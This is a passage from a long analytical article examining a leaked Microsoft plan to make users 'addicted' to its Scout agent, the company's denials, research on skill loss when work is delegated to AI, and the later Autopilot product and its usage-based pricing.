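The replies also didn't properly address the summary line, "from addictive app to agentic platform". Microsoft's phrase about an autonomous agent roughly matches "agentic platform" but leaves out "addictive app". Because the line calls the app itself addictive, Microsoft would have had to explain whether anything in its design is meant to bring people back.

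Unlike the other rows, the last one shows Microsoft responding to the worry about heavy use, but with a different measure. The plan measured retention and "intensity", which it broke down into "chats, queries, workflows, skills". Chats take some screen time, but a workflow that runs by itself every morning adds to the total while taking almost none. The Scout team could therefore improve on most of the plan's measures while its users spent less time on screen.

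### Kotaku's objection to the screen-time line

Kotaku called the line about screen time an attempt to obfuscate and argued that it answered an accusation nobody had made. Kotaku took the plan to mean practical dependence, so a promise of less screen time would be irrelevant.

Kotaku is right about the plan. Shahine and Werner described ClawPilot as an app that "manages your calendar, triages your inbox, files expenses, prepares meetings" and runs recurring workflows. Someone who hands over all of those tasks will probably look at the screen less, but will also have more trouble if the app stops working.

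Kotaku also suggested a commercial motive. It claimed that AI companies can recover their enormous spending only by selling people's data or by hooking customers "to the point of no return" and then raising prices. That is an exaggeration, since plenty of companies live on subscriptions that their customers could cancel. But the argument helps to explain why it is odd for Microsoft to disclaim an interest in screen time. Social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer, whereas Microsoft sells workplace software mostly by subscription and mainly needs customers not to leave. The Miami Herald's article calls this kind of lock-in a feature of every major software platform.

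Reporters had, however, already brought up time. In his original article of 3 June, Simons explained the leak partly by pointing to social and AI platforms that try to keep people on them for as long as possible. Landymore connected it with the criticism that AI companies make their models as engaging as they can. So Microsoft was answering a point that reporters had raised, even if Shahine and Werner hadn't. Microsoft had also used the idea of saved time before 404 Media's report, when its launch post promised that work would continue "even when your attention is elsewhere".

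Kotaku also did not address the sentence just before the one it attacked. It quoted the words "not encouraging dependency" and then insisted that the plan was about dependence, as though Microsoft had said nothing on the subject, when Microsoft had denied it. Kotaku may disbelieve the denial, and there are reasons to, but that is different from saying that Microsoft dodged the question.

Simons was more measured, writing when he added the statement to his article that it was "still hard to reconcile" with an internal call to make people addicted, even if the tool is meant to reduce screen time. He compared Microsoft's statement only with the heading. It conflicts more sharply with the sentence beneath the heading, where the product team uses nearly the same word as the statement but takes the opposite position.

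The two could be consistent if the team dropped the aim before the launch, was speaking only for itself, or used "addicted" loosely. Simons didn't consider any of these explanations, but Microsoft hadn't given him one either.

### Could "addicted" have been slang?

Product people sometimes call an app addictive when they only mean that users like it and open it often. If Shahine and Werner meant that, phase one was a plan for a popular app, and the leak embarrassed Microsoft mainly because of their choice of word. Landymore partly took this view. He advised the team in his subheading to rethink its phrasing, but he also called the phrase an alarming admission.

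Much of the plan supports the slang reading. The tasks under the heading are what any software team does with a new app. The authors also seem pleased that it is "already happening", and people don't usually tell their employer with pride that colleagues have lost control of their behaviour. "From addictive app to agentic platform" sounds like a slogan, and the person or AI tool that wrote it may have picked "addictive" largely for the alliteration.

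People who build things with AI agents also use the word "addicted". OpenClaw's website displays a post, evidently as a recommendation, from a user who says they are "addicted to building" thanks to OpenClaw and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A less comfortable example is *Just One More Prompt* by steipete, the online name of OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. It is the text of a talk he gave in London to Claude Code Anonymous, a meet-up named after Anthropic's coding agent. He jokingly introduced himself as a "Claudoholic", but the talk became more serious. He described texting friends at 4am and finding them still awake, and spending nearly all his waking hours working with agents. After building an app to reach those agents from his phone, he realised that he had made it for "better access to my drug". He said he was trying to control the habit and "failing quite hard", and he thought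 it had reached an unhealthy level.

Steinberger was talking about programming, which some people find absorbing in a way that filing expenses probably never will be. But his talk shows that people in the community OpenClaw came from could use "addicted" as a joke and a fair description at the same time.

The grammar of the plan's heading makes it harder to explain as slang. Someone who says "I'm addicted to this app" is praising it, but "make people addicted" describes doing something to others. The aim stated under the heading, in plain English, was for people to depend on the app daily. "Depend" isn't slang for liking something, so that aim was literal even if the heading was a figure of speech.

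Shahine and Werner also used other words for popularity in a joint interview on Microsoft's developer site. Werner describes his guiding idea as "gravity", meaning giving a project so much influence that people with new ideas want to join it. Shahine replies that he has since heard from hundreds if not thousands of people, including customers impatient to get the product, and that other words for this are "user pull" and "signal". "User pull" could have been the heading for phase one. But they gave the interview for publication, and most people choose their words more carefully in public, so the contrast may only show that the plan was informal.

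Outside critics disputed that such language is normal. The Miami Herald calls "addicted" nonstandard in product planning, particularly for business software. John Licato, who teaches AI at the University of South Florida, told Barry that addiction is "an extreme, often harmful dependence" and should not be the goal of any software tool. Licato's definition is sound, but it can't establish what the two authors meant, because if they were using slang, they didn't mean the word literally.

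Shahine and Werner probably wanted people to find ClawPilot hard to give up, not just to like it, though they probably didn't want anybody to use it compulsively.

Microsoft didn't offer the slang explanation in either reply. On *Press*, a page of his personal website, Shahine lists interviews and articles about Scout without mentioning the leak or explaining the wording. The omission isn't surprising, since few people would put such a story on their press page. He comes closest when he describes one interview as covering why he and "the skeptics" are looking at different experiments, but he doesn't specify what they were sceptical about.

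Microsoft may have left the word unexplained because explaining it would have meant confirming that the document was real. And once Nadella had called the document "nonsense", the press office would have struggled to defend the word as harmless slang. This is a guess, but anyone who accepts the slang reading is being more generous to the plan than Nadella was.

### Microsoft's goal and the Scout team's plan

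Nadella wrote that addiction is not Microsoft's goal. Much of the coverage confused this with the claim that no team at Microsoft had planned to make people addicted. Neither reply contains that claim, and the plan is strong evidence against it, at least if "addicted" meant dependent.

The first claim can be true while the second is false. Suppose a bank forbids its staff to pressure customers into buying insurance, but a branch manager plans to do it anyway. The head of the bank can truthfully say that pressure selling isn't the bank's goal, even if a reporter has correctly written that a branch planned it. The branch's customers would mostly want to know what happened to the plan.

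Nadella said in his message that he wanted to "make sure that our teams are clear about this", which suggests he wasn't certain that every team already was. He may have meant it as routine emphasis, but he didn't claim that no team had ever thought otherwise.

Several outlets described one team's plan as the whole company's aim. The headline of 404 Media's first report says Microsoft wants to make people addicted, while the article more carefully attributes the goal to "the people developing the product". Kotaku wrote of the corporation's "immediate intention", and Simons of what the company "explicitly wants". Windows Central's headline then said Nadella denied claims about what Microsoft wants. The Decoder and Battelle Media were more precise. The Decoder wrote of a vice president's plan, and Battelle Media of a goal for "his team".

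The broader accusation, that Microsoft wants to addict people, was easier for the company to answer because its chief executive can speak with some authority about its goals. But a denial about those goals doesn't answer the charge that the Scout team wrote a plan to addict people.

The distinction only partly helps Nadella, because he also wrote that "we are doing the exact opposite". If "we" included the Scout team, he was describing the team's work as well as the company's aims, and the plan contradicts him unless the team never acted on it. He may have meant Microsoft's AI work in general, which would fit the rest of his message.

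Customers also have less reason than Nadella to care about the difference between the Scout team's intentions and Microsoft's. A company acts through its teams, and for somebody who uses Scout all day, the intentions of the people who build it matter more than those of Microsoft as a whole. The Miami Herald rightly asks whether those people see reliance as a benefit for customers or for Microsoft. Neither the plan's published lines nor the replies make this clear.

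The company statement is harder to defend in this way than Nadella's "non goal", because Microsoft was describing Scout, not the company's general aims, and the team that wrote phase one also built Scout. The statement and the plan could still both be accurate if the team had abandoned the aim by the launch, or if Microsoft used "dependency" to mean something worse than relying on a tool every day. But Microsoft didn't claim that the team had abandoned the aim, and that meaning of "dependency" would make the denial much narrower than it sounds.

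## Can people come to depend on an agent that saves them screen time?

People can come to depend on an agent that saves them screen time, and the time saved may be the reason. Microsoft's statement contrasted "more screen time" with "more time back", which suggests that people who spend less time with a product depend on it less. That assumption is reasonable for a social feed, but not for an agent that works while its user does something else.

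### What screen time measures

People can use a feed only by looking at it, so those who lose control of the habit spend extra hours on a screen. Much of the harm comes from taking those hours from sleep, work or time with other people. Screen time is therefore a rough but fair sign of compulsive use.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab suggests that the same goes for chatbots. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful results. People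 who spent longer with ChatGPT each day scored higher on both at the end, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores.

The trial is relevant to compulsive use, but it is weak evidence that spending more time with a chatbot causes it. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not how long people talked, so people already prone to dependence may have talked for longer. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial had no baseline. Use was also light, averaging just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user stayed under 28 minutes.

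Among heavier users, non-personal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones, which suggests that a work tool isn't safe just because it is businesslike. Fang and colleagues describe a "technology-dependent" pattern in which people turn to the chatbot for advice, explanations and ideas, with little emotion on either side. They suggest this pattern might reflect a growing reliance on AI for decisions, though they didn't test this.

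Still, everyone in the trial was having conversations, whereas Scout does much of its work without them. If Scout does cut screen time, compulsive use is probably the smaller worry, and Microsoft's statement offers some reassurance about it.

Low screen time doesn't rule out practical dependence on Scout. A worker who looks at it for two minutes a day might hardly use it, or might have handed it nearly all of their work.

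### An invented example: 60 emails a day

Suppose an office manager receives 60 emails a day and spends a minute on each. An agent then takes over 48 of them, or 80%. The manager now spends 15 minutes a day reviewing: 12 on the messages that the agent passes on, and three glancing over what it did with the rest. (All these figures are invented.)

Time on email has fallen by 75%, saving the manager 45 minutes. But the manager now relies on the agent for most of the task, so how much an outage would disrupt the work depends on whether the manager can still do it alone. Suppose that after a year the manager no longer knows which suppliers expect early payment or who has to approve what, and each of the 48 messages would take two minutes without the agent instead of one.

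| Situation | Minutes on email that day | Compared with before the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 60 | |
| Agent running | 15 | 45 fewer |
| Outage, skill intact | 60 | The same |
| Outage, skill faded | 108 | 48 more |

During the outage, a manager who still has the skill loses only the time the agent would have saved that day. If the skill has faded, the work takes 93 minutes longer than on a normal day, and the manager will probably make more mistakes.

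Even then, the agent would save the manager time overall unless outages occurred on nearly every other working day. "Time back" is therefore a poor measure of the harm from dependence, because a manager can depend heavily on the agent and still save time.

The count leaves out bad timing, such as an outage on the day payroll is due. It also leaves out permanent loss of the service. If the employer cancels it, or the manager moves to a company that doesn't have it, email takes 108 minutes every day until the skill returns. Three minutes for 48 messages is less than four seconds each, so the manager is also unlikely to catch many of the agent's errors.

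The saving itself is plausible. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved knowledge workers time, though it didn't detectably change their mix of tasks. (Knowledge workers are people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information.)

In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) mentions press coverage of how much the disruption affected office work. For the study, knowledge workers went without language models for four days and kept diaries, which revealed gaps in how they worked without the tools. Such diaries are good evidence of practical dependence, but they can't show whether anyone's skills had faded, because that would require knowing how well people worked before they had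 the tools.

*Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers' productivity before, during and after a country's temporary ban on ChatGPT. During the ban, productivity fell by 15.2% among novices, who had joined the code-sharing site GitHub fairly recently, but did not change significantly among intermediate and advanced developers. The study describes the novices' recovery as incomplete four weeks after the ban ended, but it also reports that by then no group differed significantly from the pre-ban period, so a lasting effect is doubtful.

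Some of the novices may never have had the skill that ChatGPT was supplying, a case the email example leaves out. A new employee who starts work with an agent already sorting the inbox would likewise have no skill of their own to fall back on, and wouldn't remember losing one.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

The idea that people come to depend on automation is older than language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation: if a machine does the routine work and leaves the exceptions to a person, the person no longer gets the practice needed to handle them.

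Six Microsoft researchers, working with Lee of Carnegie Mellon University, have applied this argument to AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. They also described a shift from doing tasks to overseeing them, much like the manager in the email example.

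The survey offers only indirect evidence about practical dependence. It relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show anyone losing a skill. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some participants confused using less effort with thinking less critically. Someone who barely thinks about an email because the draft was good may still know how to write one.

The survey hints that, for some workers, the employer gets the "time back". Forty-four participants mentioned lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically. One, a sales representative, used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to ponder the results. Microsoft published this research on overreliance about a year before Scout's launch, though there is no sign that the Scout team used it.

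Stronger evidence requires taking the AI away, as Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first trial, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some were given an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the others worked without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

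Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded anybody who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant could help weak participants reach that threshold. So they ran the experiment again with a test at the start, and analysed the results of 585 people. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, but was still statistically significant. People who had used the assistant also skipped slightly more problems, though that difference could have been due to chance.

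How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second trial, 61% of those with the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the opening test. Using Scout is closer to asking for answers, since its purpose is to get the task done.

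These trials bear on practical dependence. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't make an adult forget fractions, so the people who asked for answers probably missed some practice and got used to not trying. They also had little reason to try, because wrong answers had no consequences for them, whereas an office manager with an angry supplier on the phone would try harder.

In medicine, there is evidence from professionals over months and years. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors got worse at colonoscopies without AI after their clinics began using it routinely. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of those colonoscopies, down from 28.4%.

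*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as an early signal because a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned against concluding that AI alone was to blame (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

A newer trial didn't find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither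 group's share after AI differed significantly from its share before.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the disagreement. Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss may be real but temporary. If so, the office manager's bad days would end once the old routine came back.

However, the experienced Norwegians may have kept their skills only because they never relied on AI much. They found no more polyps with it than without it. The less experienced ones benefited from it, but they were also learning the job during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

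Both colonoscopy studies bear on practical dependence, but the doctors in them still did the whole examination themselves, while Scout's users may hand over entire tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that an agent given an entire task may also plan it and carry it out, whereas most earlier research covers people who take advice and make the decision themselves. Handing over a whole task removes more practice than taking advice does, so the loss of skill could well be greater, but that is a guess. None of these studies tested Scout or followed office workers who had delegated their email to an agent for months.

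### Calculators, calendars and harmless dependence

If people come to depend on Scout, it doesn't follow that anyone has wronged them. Most adults would struggle to do long division without a calculator or remember next month's appointments without a calendar, and few of them regret it. Lee and colleagues recall that arithmetic teachers objected to calculators, as Socrates had objected to writing. Those critics were partly right, since people did lose some ability, but the loss mostly turned out not to matter much, so anyone who thinks dependence on Scout is different has to explain why.

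*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that delegation can count as harmless when the tool is reliable and people rarely need the skill it replaces for anything important. A calculator easily meets both conditions. Scout might meet them for filing expenses. It does less well on email, because a manager who reads the department's messages also learns which customers are unhappy and which colleagues are overloaded, and needs that knowledge for other work. In June Scout was also still experimental, so it was too early to call it reliable.

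The effect of delegating work may also depend on what a person has already learned. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) argues that handing over mental work is a concern only when people do it before forming their own understanding. On that view, an experienced manager loses little by delegating routine replies, while a trainee who has never written them may miss practice that teaches the rest of the job. The fall in productivity among novice developers during the ChatGPT ban is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it.

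People can also come to depend on an agent's supplier, even if they keep their own skills. An agent that has spent a year learning one person's habits is harder to replace than a calculator, which works without a subscription and can be swapped for any other brand if it breaks. The company that runs the agent can change it, withdraw it or raise its price, and the customer's dependence gives the company power over them.

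None of this makes it wrong to build a tool that people would miss, since most useful products are like that. A team that wants to be useful and a team that wants people to depend on its product would build many of the same features. They would disagree about a feature that made Scout easier to leave but no less useful, such as a way to move its record of a worker's habits to a competing product. Customers would want that feature, but a team aiming for daily dependence would have a reason not to build it.

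## Who accepted the replies, and what happened to the plan and the product?

Few who wrote about the replies took Microsoft at its word. 404 Media and Kotaku rejected them, Simons found the company statement hard to reconcile with the plan, and Windows Central couldn't tell whom to believe. The technology writer John Battelle was the most favorable, but he was judging Nadella's stance more than the accuracy of his message.

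### Addiction and advertising

Battelle wrote on his site, Battelle Media, that Nadella was wise to distance himself "early, loudly, and often". Talk of addiction, he argued, has become a proxy for criticism of advertising, the business model behind apps such as Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. He saw the same complaint spreading to AI, where children are said to be hooked on chatbots and programmers on coding agents. He expected it to grow stronger because OpenAI was building an advertising platform largely modelled on Instagram's. Microsoft, by his account, has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies and has had the least success at making addictive consumer apps. If so, Microsoft gives up little by rejecting addiction as an aim.

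Nadella was early, since his message came within two days of the leak, but "loudly" is a doubtful description of a note to about 50 engineers. Battelle didn't ask whether the Scout team had dropped its aim, so his approval is no evidence that it had. Charging by usage, like advertising, earns a company more when people use its product more, and that autumn Microsoft announced that it would charge for Scout's successor this way.

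MediaPost, which covers the advertising industry, saw an opportunity for advertisers in the same story. Advertisers have traditionally sought clicks, screen time and scrolling, but an agent that works in the background produces little of these, so MediaPost suggested that "addiction or something similar" could become the next metric. If people find and buy products through an agent, brands will want to know how attached they are to it. In Semafor's example, Scout orders lunch from Chipotle. A worker who relies on Scout for this might never look at another menu, which would be valuable to whichever restaurant Scout picks.

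MediaPost was guessing about where shopping by AI agent might lead, and it cited no plan by Microsoft to put advertising in Scout. Employers pay for the agent and would have good reason to object if sponsors influenced how it spent their money.

### Did corporate buyers care?

An article from TheStreet in the Miami Herald predicted that the leak would come up when IT departments assessed Scout. It said many organisations had bought Microsoft's software because of public promises about productivity, security and control, and the plan suggested the product team had dependency in mind as well. It said this would not necessarily put buyers off. The article appeared on the evening of 4 June and discusses neither reply, so its forecast is not a judgement on Microsoft's answer.

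It is hard to tell whether the forecast came true, because companies usually question their suppliers in private. By the autumn, several of the consultants and resellers who advise those companies were writing and talking about the cost of Microsoft's agents. That doesn't show that buyers had forgiven or forgotten the leak, because resellers help clients set budgets and have no obvious reason to bring it up.

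### The entry in the OECD's monitor

The harshest description of Scout appears in an online monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor lists events in which AI has caused harm or might do so. One entry, *Microsoft's AI Assistant 'Scout' Designed to Foster User Addiction, Raising Harm Concerns*, describes the leak as revealing that Microsoft intentionally designed Scout to make users addicted.

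The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has already harmed someone, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. It classifies Scout as a hazard because a plan to make users addicted could lead to psychological dependency, but the news report behind the entry contains no evidence that anyone has been harmed. The entry describes the replies from Nadella and the company as an effort to counteract the framing, but still classifies Scout as a hazard. That seems fair, because stating good intentions doesn't remove a risk, although a product that reads its users' mail easily meets the standard of "could plausibly lead to harm".

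The summary and reasoning in the OECD entry are both labelled "AI generated", and the OECD asks readers in a disclaimer not to report the monitor's contents as the official views of the organisation or its members. The entry also contains mistakes that a careful editor would probably have caught. It lists the affected group as consumers and the business function as customer service, although Microsoft built Scout for office workers. More seriously, it presents a heading in a team's plan as a finding about how Microsoft designed the product.

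### The plan and its authors after June

Nadella kept talking about the product but has made no known public comment on the leaked plan since his message of early June. On an earnings call in late July, he confirmed that Microsoft would combine its Copilot tools and its new Autopilots into a single app, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI ‘super app’* (2026). In September he wrote on X that Microsoft was building Copilot as "a new OS for work".

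No public explanation of the wording by Omar Shahine or Jakob Werner has come to light, nor has any report that either man lost or changed his job because of it. Microsoft's author page for Shahine describes him as the head of Scout. The page uses the product's old name, so it may be out of date, but it does not indicate that he followed the suggestion to "go work elsewhere".

There is also no public record of a revised plan or of new guidance telling teams not to aim for dependence. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because managers could have passed on Nadella's instruction without any reporter hearing of it.

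The closest thing to new direction is a later internal memo that Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge of Copilot, wrote before the new app came out. The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race* describes the memo, based on The Information's reporting. Andreou told staff that the team had "stripped out what wasn't working", including an AI podcast feature, and that Copilot should concentrate on "real work". This fits Nadella's talk of adding real value. But Andreou was explaining which features to keep, and an agent that does real work is the kind people come to rely on.

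### From Scout to Autopilot

On 25 September Microsoft launched a redesigned Copilot app with three main parts, called Home, Code and Autopilot. Home combines the Copilot chatbot with Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks. Code builds small programs from descriptions in ordinary language. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Autopilot as "previously called Scout", and *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) calls it a renamed and revamped version of Scout.

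Microsoft changed more than the name. Quickenden (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot*, describes Scout as AI that runs on the user's machine, whereas Autopilot runs in Microsoft's cloud and keeps working after the user goes offline. A worker gives Autopilot a name, a role and a goal. It can then watch Teams channels, follow up on conversations, remind colleagues of deadlines and repeat regular jobs without a prompt. People can mention it in Teams and Outlook as they would a colleague.

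All this makes practical dependence more likely than it was with the June app. An agent that chases other people's deadlines takes over a whole responsibility, and a team could come to rely on one member's Autopilot without having chosen to use it. At the launch, Andreou said the autonomy that makes a long-running agent good also makes it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin", but he was talking about control, not the skills workers might lose.

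The name "Autopilot" is older than the leak, so Microsoft did not coin it to replace "Scout" after the embarrassment. Fortune (2026) first reported it in May as Microsoft's internal name for a new agent feature. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Reportedly Working on New AI Super App*, published a day later, also mentions a leaked screenshot of the planned app that showed an agent named Scout. Microsoft was therefore using both names before 404 Media published anything, and at the June launch it presented Scout as the first of its "Autopilots".

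No public evidence connects the leak to the name change, and Microsoft had a more ordinary reason to simplify its names. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, notes that critics had complained that the sprawling set of Copilot products confused customers. If Microsoft wanted clarity, the new name was an imperfect choice, because Asböck (2026), in *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*, had to warn administrators not to confuse the new agent with the Autopilot in Intune, the service they had used to permit Scout on company computers.

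Organisations in Frontier had been able to try Scout since June, but Autopilot first went to a smaller private preview at the end of September. Herrera reported then that Microsoft had set no date for general availability and that a broad release would depend on how testers rated it. On 17 November, the opening day of Microsoft's Ignite conference, Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced that Autopilot would begin rolling out to Frontier customers that day. Home became generally available the same day, with Code to follow within weeks, so Autopilot's release was the most cautious of the three.

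### What Autopilot costs

Microsoft used to sell Copilot to businesses mainly at a fixed price per person. A standard business licence costs $30 a month and still covers everyday work such as chat, summaries and drafting in Word or PowerPoint. Cowork, Code, Autopilot and the most advanced AI models are billed by usage. To access them, a user needs credits as well as the licence, and the employer has to turn credits on.

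The unit of payment is the Copilot Credit, which costs one cent. According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*, the number of credits a task uses depends on the AI model, how long it runs, how much background material it needs and what actions it takes. Microsoft has given rough sizes for tasks:

| Task | Credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light, such as a weekly status update from a handful of sources | Up to 300 | Up to $3 |
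| Medium, such as a briefing, spreadsheet and slides for one meeting | Up to 700 | Up to $7 |
| Heavy, such as finding patterns in months of product data | Over 700 | Over $7 |

A worker who ran one light task at the top of that range every working day would spend about $60 a month, twice the price of the licence. On stage at Ignite, Microsoft executive Judson Althoff gave a more expensive example, in which he prepared for a speech with Copilot, Cowork and Code and set up an Autopilot to continue some of the work over the weekend. Quickenden (2026), in *AI Economics*, reports that the two-hour session used around 10,000 credits, or $100. Quickenden thought this could be a bargain for what it produced, but calculated that 200 employees doing the same once a month would cost their company $20,000 a month.

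Neither example shows what Autopilot alone costs, because Althoff used several tools at once. In September, Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) complained that Microsoft had not published how many credits a typical day of Autopilot would use. Budgeting for an agent that starts work on its own is especially hard without that figure.

Microsoft has a sound reason to charge this way. In *Protect your wallet*, Niiranen (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that the work needed for a task "can vary significantly" once agents are involved, so the price should depend on the work. Conventional software costs very little to run for one more customer, but every action by an AI agent uses computing power that costs money. With a flat fee, light users would subsidise heavy ones, or Microsoft would lose money on the customers who used the product most.

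### What does Microsoft gain when people use it more?

With a fixed licence, Microsoft earns the same from a worker who opens Copilot once a week as from one who uses it all day, though the heavier user costs more to serve. Microsoft gains nothing directly from use beyond what is needed to secure the renewal. With metering, every extra task adds to Microsoft's profit, as long as a credit sells for more than the computing behind it costs.

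Microsoft is open about wanting that growth. Nicole Dezen, its chief partner officer, said in September that easier billing would let resellers concentrate on winning users, showing the product's value and "expanding customer consumption over time". She was talking about Copilot Business, the version for smaller companies, and didn't list Autopilot among the eligible services. Such language is normal in cloud computing, where customers have paid by usage for years. For that reason, John Snyder, who runs the reseller Net Friends, told Millward that the billing change was "unlikely to be a big deal".

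Still, Dezen's aim resembles one part of the leaked plan. Shahine and Werner had boasted of ClawPilot's "intensity of usage". Heavy use of its successor costs customers credits, so the usage that showed the tool's popularity in the spring is now a source of income. Nothing suggests that the two men were thinking about billing when they wrote the plan.

Autopilot can spend credits while its user is asleep, so Microsoft can earn more from people who look at a screen less. The company statement's line about "more time back" is therefore compatible with the new business model, which also makes it less reassuring. Microsoft has a financial reason to want companies to hand over as much work as possible and find it difficult to take back, even though it has none to want compulsive use of Autopilot.

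Some details of the design encourage spending. Asböck reports that every Copilot user will see the metered features, including people who can't use them because their employer hasn't paid for them. When an administrator creates a spending policy, it allows new agents and services by default as they appear, and Niiranen wonders who would be reckless enough to leave that setting on. Spataro writes that Copilot may recommend moving a complex request from Chat, which is covered by the flat fee, to Cowork, which is metered, though the user has to agree first.

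Heil (2026) reports in *Copilot Spending Policies* that new Copilot Business purchases by small companies come with usage-based billing switched on and a default limit of 4,000 credits per user, about $40 a month. Before the change took effect on 2 November, Millward reported Microsoft's assurance that it would bill nothing until an administrator had created a spending policy, which is slightly at odds with Heil's account. A user who ran a 300-credit task every working day would reach the limit in the third week.

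Some workers already run out sooner than that. Chris Regan, managing partner of the reseller B&R Business Solutions, told Millward that people he would never have expected to use AI agents were hitting their quotas a week into the month and repeatedly asking for more. This is close to what would have happened if phase one of the plan had worked outside Microsoft, but a very useful tool would lead to the same behaviour. Regan didn't identify the agents these people were using, and most of his customers were still within what their licences included.

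Unlike a flat fee, metering also gives employers a reason to limit how often staff use an agent, because they will ask whether the work was worth the bill. Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice president, made this point against rival companies, arguing that businesses may ration access when every task has a meter. Her argument applies equally to Autopilot. Administrators can set budgets for a whole organisation or a group, cap individual users and receive alerts as spending rises. Workers who reach the limit of their ordinary licence can let Copilot choose the model at no extra charge instead of buying credits.

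Workers can also see how many credits they have used and when. That is more than Scout's settings offered in June, because it shows how much work they hand over. It doesn't show whether they could still do that work themselves, which matters most when a company wants to spend less. A company can quickly halve an agent's budget, but if its staff have forgotten how to do the agent's work, it will probably have to restore the budget.
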